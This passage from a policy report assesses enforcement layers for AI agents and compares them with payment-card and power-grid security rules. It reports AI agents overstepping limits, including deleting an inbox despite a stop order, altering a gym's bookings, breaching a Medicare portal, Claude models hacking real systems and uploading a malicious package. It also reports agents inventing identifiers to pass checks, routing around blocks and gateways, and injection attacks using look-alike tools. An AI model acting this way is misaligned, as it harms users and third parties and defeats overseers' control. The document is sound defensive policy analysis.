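CaMeL completes fewer tasks mainly because it must commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a maintenance record shows that the agent needs to look up a second machine, the agent can do so only if the plan already allowed for it. Stronger models plan better, and the loss on the industrial benchmark was 13.4 points for the best two, compared with the average of 21.6. CaMeL also costs more to run because it processes more text. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it needed 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent on a typical AgentDojo task.

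The fall from 100% to 80% in Kodathala's test came from blocking one legitimate payment to a new payee. A bank could avoid this by holding such payments for an employee to review, but someone would then have to check every new supplier.

False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks but raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. Suppose a bank's agent carries out 1,000 jobs a day and one of them is an attack. Such a monitor would interrupt about 293 harmless jobs to catch it. Fixed limits on payees and amounts should raise far fewer false alarms, but they only work against dangers that someone can write down precisely.

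An agent can still fail at its task when an enforcement layer blocks its unsafe actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions in one set of tests, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented customer identifiers to pass authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after a block. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), however, a layer with fixed rules made agents both safer and more successful, because the actions it blocked would have quietly corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish.

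Checking an action against fixed rules takes very little time. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to respond. Checks in payment systems take longer, but only a fraction of a second. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment agents, gives a median of 53 milliseconds, and in *APEX* (2026) a payment request took 87 milliseconds with the policy and 8 without. Neither delay would matter for a supplier's invoice, and a language model is too slow for the fastest grid equipment even without a check. The delays that matter come after a block, when the agent has to try again or wait for a person.

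### How close the tests come to critical systems

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, an assistant reads someone's balance, pays their bills and updates their password. This work is much closer to helping a bank's customer than to running a bank's payment system, where many employees have different permissions and several agents may share the same limits.

The hospital tests are more realistic, and their results are mixed. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) compared fixed rules alone with fixed rules plus an AI checker. The rules alone blocked 196 actions, but only 71 of them were wrong. One rule caused half of the 125 unnecessary blocks. It rejected statements about a task's status, mostly that the task was complete, whenever there was no defined way to check them. With the AI checker added, no run let an error through, but unnecessary blocks rose to 404.

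The share of justified blocks also varied by model. With rules alone, it was 73% for Gemma-4-31B, a small model, and 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The stronger model probably made fewer mistakes, so a larger share of its blocks were false alarms. If so, the layer will seem more of a nuisance as agents improve, and hospital staff may press for looser rules just when they have stopped watching the agent closely.

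Narrow procedural rules seem to cause less trouble. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested agents that research drug safety and need approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. The enforcement layer blocked all 40 unauthorised queries, and each time the agent obtained approval and tried again. Its answers were as accurate as before but took longer.

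The evidence is thinnest for utilities. The industrial benchmark in the CaMeL tests covers equipment management, but analysing maintenance data is a much safer job for an agent than operating valves. For the grid, *TwinGridShield* (2026) proposes a layer that tests each command on a mathematical model of the network before letting it through. The layer blocks the command if the model predicts a breach of operating limits or if the check itself fails. This partly answers the objection that a fixed rule cannot determine whether disconnecting a line is safe.

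The layer would still need correct data about the rest of the network. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews earlier work on grid agents, including *TwinGridShield*, and notes that none of it tests the effect of corrupting the data that both the agent and the layer rely on. If a faulty meter showed a heavily loaded line as nearly idle, the agent might propose a dangerous switch and the layer might approve it. Running the layer on a separate machine would not help unless the layer also had separate measurements.

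Physical conditions can also change after the layer has approved an action. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 trials with simulated robots. Their system stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, and simpler filters did equally well. But when conditions changed during a task, only a system that kept monitoring could respond. Monitoring cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. A check before the action is therefore only part of the protection that a pump or gas valve needs.

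### What the results leave out

In most of these tests, the researchers knew what kinds of harm to expect. People with detailed descriptions of the risks wrote the rules in *AgentSpec* that stopped every hazardous robot task, but a hospital doesn't have such descriptions of its future mistakes. When a language model wrote the rules and the researchers tried them on unseen cases, the rules caught 96% of the risky robot tasks, 87% of the risky programs and five of eight driving violations.

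A layer may also enforce only a small part of a real policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) examines agents that work with medical records under a policy of 88 rules, written for the test. Earlier researchers had turned only 23 of those rules into checks by hand. An automated method covered more, but no check on tool calls could apply to tasks in which the agent only looked up and reported information. If an agent misread a patient's potassium level and told the doctor it was normal, the layer would have nothing to block.

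Other actions comply with every rule but are wrong in context. Kodathala's gateway cannot stop an injected instruction to do something the current user is allowed to do, or a destructive order from an owner. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on the second benchmark used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told the tools apart without knowing which ones to trust.

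Benchmark scores also apply only when the agent's actions reach the layer. When Kodathala connected his gateway to two existing agent systems but left their built-in tools switched on, the agents used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Progent has the same gap when it runs as a separate proxy. *guardscope* (2026) can measure this gap by running a test action on each of 15 routes an action can take and comparing what the layer reports with what the operating system observed. A regulator could learn more from this kind of result than from a low attack rate on AgentDojo.

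A test run can succeed without revealing other weaknesses. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may have excessive permissions it never uses during a test, and that ordinary runs rarely include the timeouts and simultaneous requests that make shared limits fail. They want benchmarks to introduce these conditions deliberately.

### Incidents that harmed the deployer

Real incidents help show which harms an enforcement layer could prevent. Yan describes one in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

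An enforcement layer would very probably have prevented this. Software can easily recognise deletions, so the layer could have held each one until the researcher approved it. The layer would have had to sit between the agent and the mail account, without giving the agent the account's password. The same approach would suit a coding agent with access to a company's production database, which holds the live data its services use. A requirement for deployers of critical systems would not have covered a personal inbox, but it would cover a hospital whose agent deleted patient records in the same way.

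The second case, which Kodathala cites, is harder for an enforcement layer to stop. It involved *postmark-mcp*, a software package that gave agents a tool for sending email. Its publisher released 15 clean versions, then one containing code that stole emails. A gateway that checked the agent's requests would have let them through, because each was an ordinary message to an approved recipient and the theft happened inside the tool. To prevent the theft, the deployer would have needed to restrict the tool's own network connections or review each new version before installing it.

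If a bank had used this package, it would have been required to install an enforcement layer, but it could have complied with a gateway that was useless against this attack. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool should come with a description of everything it may access, send or change, which the layer could compare with the policy. These descriptions would help with honest mistakes, but a thief could supply a false one.

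### Incidents that harmed someone else

In the next three cases, someone other than the victim deployed the agent. A law that only required utilities, banks and hospitals to check their own agents would not have covered any of these cases, even where an enforcement layer could have prevented the harm.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. An enforcement layer on the user's side could have required approval for any change to someone else's booking, but only if it could recognise such a change, and it would not normally contain the gym's rules. The booking system was the better place for a check because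 it held the rules and could apply them to every request, whether from a person or an agent. The same would be true of a clinic's waiting list. ASD advises providers of online services to test their software for weaknesses and authenticate users properly.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

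An enforcement layer could have stopped the agent by allowing it to connect only to the sites needed for its task. A list of allowed sites is practical for an agent that pays invoices, but much less so for one that has to search the web, where the layer would have to detect a break-in from the requests themselves. That is a far less precise test. In either case, whoever ran the agent would have had to install the layer. Medicare could protect the portal only with the defences it would use against any intruder, and a duty to supervise its own agents would not have stopped this one.

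Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

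A rule against hacking would not have helped here, because the model's task was to hack. Permitted and harmful actions differed only in their target, so a layer at the edge of the test network could have separated them by blocking every outside connection, without judging what the model was doing. But the test network was already supposed to be closed. A second barrier would have helped only if the same configuration mistake could not open both, for example because another team had set it up and regularly tried to connect through it.

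## Payment card security rules: what a mandated safeguard achieved

For two decades, the payment card industry has required shops, banks and payment processors to follow a detailed security standard. Since March 2025, the standard has included an automated filter in front of their public web applications. This is similar to mandating an enforcement layer for AI agents, and it provides evidence that tests can't about what happens when thousands of organisations have to install a safeguard and prove that they have.

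### A private standard backed by contracts

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Visa led the development of the first version in 2004. Two years later, Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) to develop it further. Its 12 main requirements range from network security to staff policies, and the 2016 version divided them into 851 controls.

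US federal law doesn't require compliance with the standard, although a few states refer to it in their own laws. Contracts make it binding. A merchant that wants to take cards needs an account with a bank, the bank demands proof of compliance, and the card networks demand proof from the bank. One assessor told Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020, *Compliance Cautions*) that fines can range from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the merchant fixes the problem. A merchant whose non-compliance leads to a breach may also lose the right to process card payments. PCI SSC, the council that writes the rules, leaves enforcement to others, as its chief technology officer explained in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*.

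According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), the proof of compliance a merchant must give depends on how many card transactions it handles a year. Merchants with more than six million need an on-site audit by a qualified assessor. Those with fewer than a million, including most online shops, only fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a remote scan by an approved company.

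Merchants pay the companies that check them, so those companies have a conflict of interest. A merchant that tires of failing a strict company's scans may switch to one that passes more websites. Rahaman and colleagues think the council can counter this because it approves the scanning companies and can remove them from its list.

### From a choice of safeguards to a required filter

A web application firewall sits between the internet and a website, where it inspects each request and can block any that look like an attack. In one such attack, SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a login form, hoping the website will run them.

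Such a firewall resembles an enforcement layer, but it checks requests from strangers instead of the actions of the deployer's own agent. It also relies largely on recognising known kinds of attack. A bank's list of approved payees instead specifies what is allowed, which Saltzer and Schroeder considered safer.

For years, Requirement 6.6 let merchants choose between a firewall of this kind and a review of the application. Specialists had to carry out the review at least once a year and after significant changes, and the merchant had to correct the flaws they found. Version 4.0 of the standard at first kept this choice as Requirement 6.4.1. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.4.2*, a new requirement, 6.4.2, later replaced it, and ThreatX's *PCI DSS 4.0* gives the date as 31 March 2025. The council thus went from offering a choice of two safeguards to requiring one, which is the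 step supporters of a mandate want for AI agents.

The current text, which WithPCI's *Requirement 6.4.2* reproduces, requires the filter to sit in front of the application, be running and up to date, and produce audit logs. But the merchant may set it either to block attacks or to "generate an alert that is immediately investigated", so a filter that never blocks anything can comply.

Blocking can turn away genuine customers, so there is a case for allowing alerts instead. For an agent that makes payments, however, the same wording would defeat the purpose. If the bank's layer only raised an alert about a payment to an unknown account, the money might be gone before an employee opened the alert.

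The requirement also doesn't specify how good the filter has to be. CRS (2025), an open-source project that writes rules for these firewalls, used to label its rules with the parts of PCI DSS they served. It dropped the labels because the rigid mapping had become "impractical and potentially misleading". An inspector can easily confirm that a firewall is running, but judging whether its rules are adequate takes much more skill.

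### Permitted alternatives

If a merchant has a legitimate technical or business reason why it can't meet a requirement as written, it may use a compensating control, a different safeguard that serves the same purpose. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, based on assessments of its clients and others, found that 25.4% of organisations used at least one compensating control in 2023. None used one for Requirement 6.6, perhaps because that requirement already offered a choice. Some organisations may need one now that the choice has gone.

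Version 4.0 also introduced a customised approach. For each requirement the approach covers, the council states an objective, and an organisation may design its own control if it can show an assessor that the control meets that objective. For those requirements, organisations can in effect choose between a performance rule and a prescriptive one.

The web filter's objective is to protect applications "in real time against malicious attacks", according to netnea's *WAF Operations for PCI Companies*. An alert that someone investigates afterwards arguably doesn't achieve this, so an organisation that designed its own safeguard might have to do better than one that simply followed the rule as written.

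### What the scanning companies missed

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers submitted the shop to six scanning services. After each scan, they fixed only what the service told them to fix, then rescanned until the shop passed.

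| Scanning service | Price | On the council's approved list? | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| B | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| C and D, which share a scanner | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| E | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| F | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still sent login details without encryption. All six also found that its database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two required a fix. None detected the shop's SQL injection flaws, although their traffic showed they had looked for them. The most expensive service used the same scanner as one that cost a sixth as much.

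Six services are a small sample, since the council had approved 97 companies at the time. But the researchers also examined 1,203 live websites that took card payments, using a simple tool that ran 17 of the tests without disturbing the sites. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification.

That figure probably overstates how easy the websites were to break into. The most common of these flaws, on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them, which an attacker could exploit only by tampering with a script. More serious problems were rarer, with 14% of sites letting sensitive information travel unencrypted and 5% leaving a database port open. Because banks require a scan, the researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed one, but they did not confirm it.

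The questionnaires are even harder to check. The most detailed one for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully, though a card network may fine a merchant if its non-compliance leads to a breach.

When the researchers shared their results, a council member told them that it regularly warns or removes scanning companies after customers complain. The council also changes its approval tests so that companies can't learn them in advance. But the member acknowledged that card networks and banks need efficient, automated ways to inspect compliance reports. Millions of reports arrive every quarter, and many probably get little attention. A regulator that required a certificate for every enforcement layer could easily receive more certificates than it could review closely.

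### Problems that remain under full compliance

Even perfect checks would only confirm that a merchant had followed the standard. Stevens and colleagues investigated what could still go wrong if an organisation followed every line of a security standard. Six researchers read the US tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, one security standard for the North American power grid, and PCI DSS. They identified 148 problems, 46 of them in PCI DSS.

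The researchers then asked four practitioners with experience of these standards to assess 49 of the problems, including all those with the highest risk ratings. The practitioners confirmed 36, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. For PCI DSS, one expert from an organisation on the council confirmed 18 of 20 and called the other two plausible. This supports the individual findings well, but the total of 148 depends heavily on the researchers' judgement.

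Most of the PCI DSS problems were gaps in the rules. For example, the standard required merchants to correct weaknesses found in penetration tests but set no deadline. An assessor told the researchers that companies often delay these repairs, then put one or two employees on them full-time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A company could also pass with no security controls outside the part of its network that held card data, which might let an intruder reach that part through the rest of the network.

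A gap like this doesn't mean that compliance makes a company less safe. Stevens and colleagues found only a few rules that could do that. Two extra audit checks in PCI DSS applied only to companies that had installed certain wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company could avoid the risk of failing them by not installing those controls. The researchers expected this to do little harm.

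In a clearer example, the tax rules required organisations to make staff change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. The tax authority had copied that part of its rules from old NIST guidance, which NIST had since updated twice. This supports TechNet's warning that a detailed rule can lock in outdated methods.

All four practitioners had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST says compliance programmes were never meant to be used this way. None of the three standards had a clear channel for reporting flaws in the rules themselves. But the council's draft of version 4.0 had already corrected the problem with the rest of the network, which suggests that a private body can revise its rules fairly quickly when it wants to.

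### Falling out of compliance

Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013. In November it suffered a breach that exposed the details of 40 million payment cards. Critics of the standard often cite such cases as evidence that certification means little.

Defenders of the rules reply that a company may comply on the day of its assessment and then let its controls lapse. Verizon's figures support this. Its assessors carry out interim checks some months before the annual assessment, mostly at organisations that have passed before. The share that met every requirement at this stage rose to 55.4% in 2016, but was 27.9% in 2019 and 14.3% in 2023. Verizon thinks the switch to version 4.0 of the standard took up much of companies' time in 2023.

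The latest figure calls for some caution. Verizon's main percentages for 2023 are all consistent with a sample of 63 organisations, which would mean only nine were fully compliant. A few years earlier, its database was growing by about 400 assessments a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. Verizon also sells compliance services, so it benefits when companies worry about failing to comply.

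Full compliance is also a demanding measure, because an organisation misses it by failing a single control. On average, organisations in the 2023 sample failed only 4.5% of the controls that applied to them. They did particularly well on the old Requirement 6.6, which 95.4% met, but only 47.6% fully met the requirement to test their systems and networks regularly.

Companies seem much better at putting a named safeguard in place than at testing their defences month after month, which matters for a law on enforcement layers. But the 95.4% includes companies that chose a review instead of a firewall, and it doesn't measure how many firewalls blocked attacks or how well they did so.

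### Whether the standard reduces theft

A breach at a certified company is weak evidence against the standard, because most companies that take cards are supposed to be certified. Suppose 900 of 1,000 merchants are certified, and each year 1% of them and 2% of the other 100 suffer a breach. Nine of the eleven breached merchants would be certified, even though certified merchants faced half the risk.

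Knowing whether the standard works would require comparing breach rates at compliant and non-compliant companies. The closest evidence here is Verizon's finding, reported by Violino (2015), that companies that suffered breaches tended to comply with fewer controls than average. That would be expected if the standard helped, but companies that take compliance seriously may also have better staff and bigger security budgets. Investigators also look harder for failures after a breach, when they know how the thief got in, than assessors do on a routine visit.

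Defenders also argue that card data is safer than it was before the standard, and in some respects it probably is. In Verizon's 2023 sample, 90.5% of organisations fully met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over open networks. That figure does not measure how many thefts encryption has prevented.

Other changes could have made cards safer. Chip cards are harder to copy than magnetic stripes, and some payment systems replace the card number with a temporary token that is little use to a thief. Even so, thieves compromised 60 million US payment cards in 2018, according to an estimate cited by Rahaman and colleagues. Verizon has seen no significant, widespread improvement in organisations' ability to stay compliant, despite 20 years of revisions and extra guidance. The evidence that PCI DSS leads companies to install safeguards is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduces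 theft.

### The council's guidance on AI agents

The council has begun to address AI agents but has not required an enforcement layer for them. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* (Andrew Jamieson, September 2025) is only guidance. Its single "must" is that AI systems comply with the PCI standards that already apply.

The existing standards leave a gap for AI agents. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to answer customers on its website and issue refunds. Requirement 6.4.2 requires the retailer to filter requests from the public, but not to check each refund the agent proposes. A customer who politely persuaded the agent to refund an order twice might send nothing that a web firewall would detect as an attack.

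Several of the council's recommendations would help. It says organisations should give an agent its own credentials and only the access it needs, log its actions, make one person responsible for them, and be able to switch the agent off easily. They should also control which commands it can act on, filter its output, and treat it as a potential "malicious insider" when planning for security incidents.

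The council would not let an AI system give management-level approval, but it doesn't ask that a person approve every action. In its example of an agent that installs software updates, a responsible person might approve each system separately or give blanket approval for all, depending on the risk.

For agents that pay by card, the council suggests single-use card numbers or payment tokens. The organisation could limit how much an agent can spend with them, how often it can pay, or which merchant it can pay. The council recommends these limits to reduce risk further, but says they are outside the scope of its requirements.

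## Electricity grid security rules: scope, audits and paperwork

The security rules for the North American power grid have the force of law, unlike the payment card standard, which rests on contracts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which started as a voluntary body after a blackout in 1965, writes these Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. A 2005 US law allowed NERC to set binding standards, subject to approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The CIP standards became mandatory in 2008, and companies that break them face fines. The 14 current standards cover subjects from staff training to recovery after an attack. About 1,673 organisations in the United States must comply (FERC, 2026).

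### The checkpoint in front of the controls

CIP-005 is the standard that most resembles an enforcement layer. It requires a utility to draw an electronic security perimeter around the networked computers that run its more important equipment. Traffic from outside may enter only through identified access points, which are usually firewalls. The utility must list the connections each access point allows, record a reason for each, and block everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended blocking whatever isn't explicitly allowed.

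People who work remotely must also go through a separate computer, called an intermediate system. An engineer at home logs in to it with at least two proofs of identity and works on the control equipment from there. The engineer's laptop never connects to the equipment directly, so a virus on the laptop is less likely to reach the equipment.

CIP-005 thus comes close to complete mediation of network connections, but not of actions. The access point checks where a message comes from and what kind of connection it uses. If an engineer with valid credentials sends a command that will black out a town, neither the access point nor the intermediate system has a rule against it.

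### Which systems the rules cover

The first version of the standards let each utility decide which of its assets were critical, based on its own risk assessment. The rules applied only to the computers those assets depended on, so a utility that found no critical assets had very little to do.

In April 2009, NERC's chief security officer wrote to the industry about a survey covering the second half of 2008. His letter, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), reported that only 31% of the separate companies that responded had identified at least one critical asset, and 23% at least one critical cyber asset. He thought this partly reasonable, since most small companies own nothing that the wider grid depends on. He was more concerned that only 29% of the companies that own or operate power plants, and fewer than 63% of those that own transmission lines, had identified a critical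 asset.

Assante suggested a good-faith explanation for the low numbers. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of any single large component, so no single substation looks critical. But an intruder could misuse every device in a substation, or in several substations, at once. He asked companies to assume that every asset was critical until they had shown otherwise, because many seemed to have assumed the opposite. His point applies to AI agents too, because an agent connected to 50 substations could make the same mistake at all of them.

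Other reasons were less innocent. A consultant who worked for several utilities while NERC was drafting the rules recalls in Electric Energy Online that most of them asked him only how little they could do and still avoid a fine. The rules also exempted equipment that used certain older methods of communication, so a utility could escape some duties by keeping an old connection or going back to one, even if the equipment was just as important as before. According to another article in Electric Energy Online, such exclusions and vague instructions for assessing risk let some utilities report no critical cyber assets.

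NERC's *CIP Compliance Process Bulletin* (2009) told companies in December to review their lists without waiting for the next version of the standards. NERC later replaced self-assessment with fixed criteria. Since version 5, which FERC approved in 2013, utilities have had to classify their systems as high, medium or low impact, with large control centres rated high. Fixed criteria are harder to evade, but someone still has to decide what they cover. A critic in Control Global's *The current state of cyber (in)security in the electric industry* calculated that an early set of criteria excluded about 70% of generating capacity and 88% of transmission assets.

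According to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), the protections for medium and high-impact systems cover a smaller share of the grid than they did a decade ago, and the share is still falling. Much of the new generating capacity comes from smaller sites, which outside companies often operate or maintain remotely. An attacker who took over many of these sites at once could do as much damage as one who took over a large plant.

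In March 2026, FERC approved stricter rules for low-impact systems. Utilities must authenticate remote users, protect those users' login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Tammer Haddad objected in a comment on the proposal that this was a "detection-only approach". FERC declined to require utilities to respond to what they detect, beyond the incident plans they must already have. The alert-only option in the payment card standard has a similar weakness.

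A law on enforcement layers would raise the same question of scope. The 2009 survey and California's inventory of high-risk systems suggest that many deployers would classify none of their systems as critical if the choice were left to them.

### What auditors check

*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how the standards work in practice. It is based on interviews with 22 people who had implemented, audited or drafted the standards and had an average of 15 years' experience. Most had worked on the utilities' side, so the results may lean towards the utilities' complaints.

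A common complaint was that some rules leave no room for error. For example, utilities must check for new security patches every 35 days and document the result. A utility that checks each of its 2,000 devices ten times a year, and does so correctly 99.9% of the time, will still commit about 20 violations a year, however minor. Participants said utilities most often violate the standards on perimeters, system security and configuration changes, which all demand constant work. Verizon found a similar pattern in payment card security.

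Audits rely heavily on documents. All 22 participants said preparing for one takes a lot of time, and one knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours just gathering evidence. Sixteen said some utilities take staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare for audits. Another participant described rehearsing with colleagues by playing a hostile auditor, then an overly friendly one who gets people to say more than they should. None of this makes the equipment safer, and ten participants thought the effort was out of proportion to its security value.

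According to PolicyRisk, FERC estimates the paperwork at 833,369 hours and about $64 million a year for 1,492 organisations, or roughly 560 hours and $43,000 each. This is very little for an industry worth nearly $500 billion, but the average doesn't show how hard the work is for a small town's utility with few staff.

Auditors' expertise also varies. Sixteen participants had met auditors who came from office computing and didn't understand industrial equipment. An auditor with that background could confirm that an enforcement layer was running but would struggle to judge whether its limits on a turbine were sensible.

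The best-known penalty came in January 2019, when NERC fined a company $10 million for 127 violations. Alrich (2019), the blogger who wants to keep agents out of grid systems, says they covered every CIP standard then in force. According to Tenable's *Three Key Ways to Ensure NERC Compliance*, the violations occurred between 2015 and 2018, and the fine was more than three times the previous one. NERC did not name the company, but the *Wall Street Journal* identified it as Duke Energy. One of Sahin and colleagues' interviewees said the fine "definitely got the industry's attention".

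NERC also removed details from its public notice that might have helped an attacker identify the company. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the rules work. A regulator that collected reports on enforcement layers at power plants would probably have to keep many of them secret for the same reason.

### Whether the rules made the grid safer

Aaron Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton studied how the standards affected the grid's cyber security. CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019), a summary of their work, says the standards reduced many risks but not all, and may sometimes have made some worse.

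Other research mostly agrees that the rules helped. All 22 people in the study by Sahin and colleagues said the rules provide a baseline of security. The implementation experts Ladendorff interviewed for *Effect of NERC CIP Standards on BES Reliability* thought that the grid had become more reliable and that fines had influenced how companies applied the standards. For *An Improvised Patchwork*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers about several kinds of infrastructure. They found that the two main predictors of successful cyber security policy were regulatory pressure and the nature of the threat to a company's operations.

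These are largely the opinions of insiders, many of whom earn their living from the standards. They are not a comparison of attacks on utilities with and without the rules, which would be hard to make because the rules apply to the whole industry and successful attacks are rare. Still, the people who complain most about the paperwork generally aren't asking to abolish the rules. Seventeen of the 22 considered fines essential to compliance, and 12 thought the existing fines were too weak a deterrent. The standards probably raised the minimum level of security but took time that the better utilities could have spent on something more useful.

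The interviews also give only partial support to the argument that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. Most participants said the older standards were very prescriptive, and 16 warned that such rules can go out of date. The password rules, for instance, still require a mix of character types, and one participant said this prevents utilities from using longer, simpler passphrases. But 14 participants said newer NERC standards that set only a goal could be difficult for utilities. The supply chain standard requires a plan for managing supplier risks but does not specify its contents in detail, and many utilities struggled to put one into practice.

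Size explains some of this disagreement. Large utilities have specialists who can design their own safeguards and don't want NERC to tell them how, while small ones often want step-by-step instructions. TechNet and the banking groups, which argue for flexibility, mostly represent organisations with the resources to use it.

### An agent in the control room

NERC has no CIP standard specifically for AI agents. It told FERC that its roadmap would evaluate the standards against new technologies, including AI. The roadmap was published in January 2026, and none of its recommendations for new or changed standards concerned AI. The roadmap's list of risks includes attacks on AI tools. In its example, an attacker corrupts the data behind an automatic voltage system, which then keeps changing transformer settings until the grid becomes unstable. The list does not include agents making dangerous mistakes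 when there is no attacker.

*CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists 21 risks, and attacks on AI tools came 18th when NERC asked the industry to rank them. This is weak evidence that utilities are unconcerned, because there were only 88 responses, the scores were close together, and about half the responses showed signs that people had tired of the long list.

The existing standards apply to some agents, depending on how a utility connects them. Suppose a transmission company uses an agent to prepare switching orders, the instructions for opening and closing circuit breakers when a line needs maintenance. Two lines supply a city and together carry 700 megawatts, but each can safely carry only 600. The agent, working from an old forecast, proposes disconnecting one line in the early evening, which would put all 700 megawatts on the other.

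The company runs a large control centre, so its control systems are high impact. It could connect the agent in three ways.

| Where the agent runs | What the CIP standards mainly require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| On the office network, drafting orders from exported data | Little, because the agent has no live connection to the grid | Whether the operator notices the mistake |
| Outside the perimeter, sending orders to the control system | An access point that allows only approved connections | Whether the order is safe |
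| Inside the perimeter, as part of the control system | Patching, account controls, logging and tests of changes | Whether the order is safe |

In the first arrangement, the agent probably falls outside the standards. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* explains that the standards cover systems that have a real-time connection to the grid and can affect it within 15 minutes. An agent whose drafts wait for an operator to read them has no such connection, even if the operator approves nearly all of them.

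In the second case, the order reaches the access point from an approved computer over an approved connection, so the access point lets it through. The intermediate system might not be involved. NERC's long-standing definition of interactive remote access covers access by a person and excludes communication between systems. An agent that sends its orders automatically looks more like a system than a person, so it could face one fewer barrier than an engineer who does the same job from home.

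The third arrangement brings the most duties. The company would have to control the agent's account, log security events and test changes to its software. These rules would make it harder for an outsider to tamper with the agent, but they do not require the company to check whether the other line can carry 700 megawatts.

An enforcement layer could calculate the load on the remaining line and refuse any order that would take it above 600 megawatts. NERC's separate operating standards cover part of this gap, because they require certified operators in the control room and require companies to keep the grid within its limits. But those standards let the company decide how to stop a bad order from an agent. A company that relies on an operator's approval risks approval fatigue.

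The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. If a contractor hid instructions in a maintenance request and the agent followed them, the company would probably have to report an attempted attack. But if the agent used the wrong forecast by mistake, the company would have no attack to report under the CIP rules, and other utilities with the same agent might never hear about the error.

For now, a restriction that isn't about AI keeps many agents away from grid controls. Utilities can't run medium or high-impact systems in the cloud, according to Energy Central, and the most capable AI models generally run in data centres owned by developers or cloud companies. A utility that wanted an agent inside the perimeter would therefore need a model it could run on its own computers. NERC is working on standards for cloud services as a high-priority project, and it could remove this obstacle before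 it writes any rule about what agents may do.

### How long it takes to change the standards

NERC's recent changes for virtualization show how slowly the standards can adapt. Virtualization lets one physical computer do the work of several, and it was already common in ordinary offices when NERC opened Project 2016-02, which produced the changes. NERC submitted 11 revised standards in July 2024, and FERC (2026) approved them in March 2026. Under the order's timetable, utilities have at least 24 months to prepare, and the new versions become mandatory in July 2028. Utilities may adopt them earlier if they notify their regional regulator.

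Participants in the study by Sahin and colleagues said changes typically take two to four years, but NERC wrote a standard on monitoring internal networks in about a year after FERC ordered it to. One participant feared that the drafters had underestimated how much work that standard would create.

Some of the delay is justified. NERC needs broad agreement across the industry, and a badly designed rule can make the grid less reliable. One participant gave the example of the small generators that restart the grid after a blackout. If the security rules cost more than these plants earn, their owners may close them. Other causes are harder to defend. The drafters are volunteers with other jobs, and one participant had seen people from small utilities join drafting teams just to keep low-impact systems out of a standard.

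Exceptions let a rule accommodate unusual equipment without being rewritten. Under the old standards, a utility whose equipment couldn't meet certain requirements had to apply for an exception and propose another safeguard. NERC wanted to let utilities decide when they needed an exception and justify it to auditors later. FERC accepted the change but worried that nobody would know how often utilities used exceptions. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, make utilities report each use, and send FERC a yearly summary. A similar reporting duty in California's SB 833 would at least have shown how often agencies used the exception to its human approval requirement.

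## Mandatory pre-trade controls at brokers

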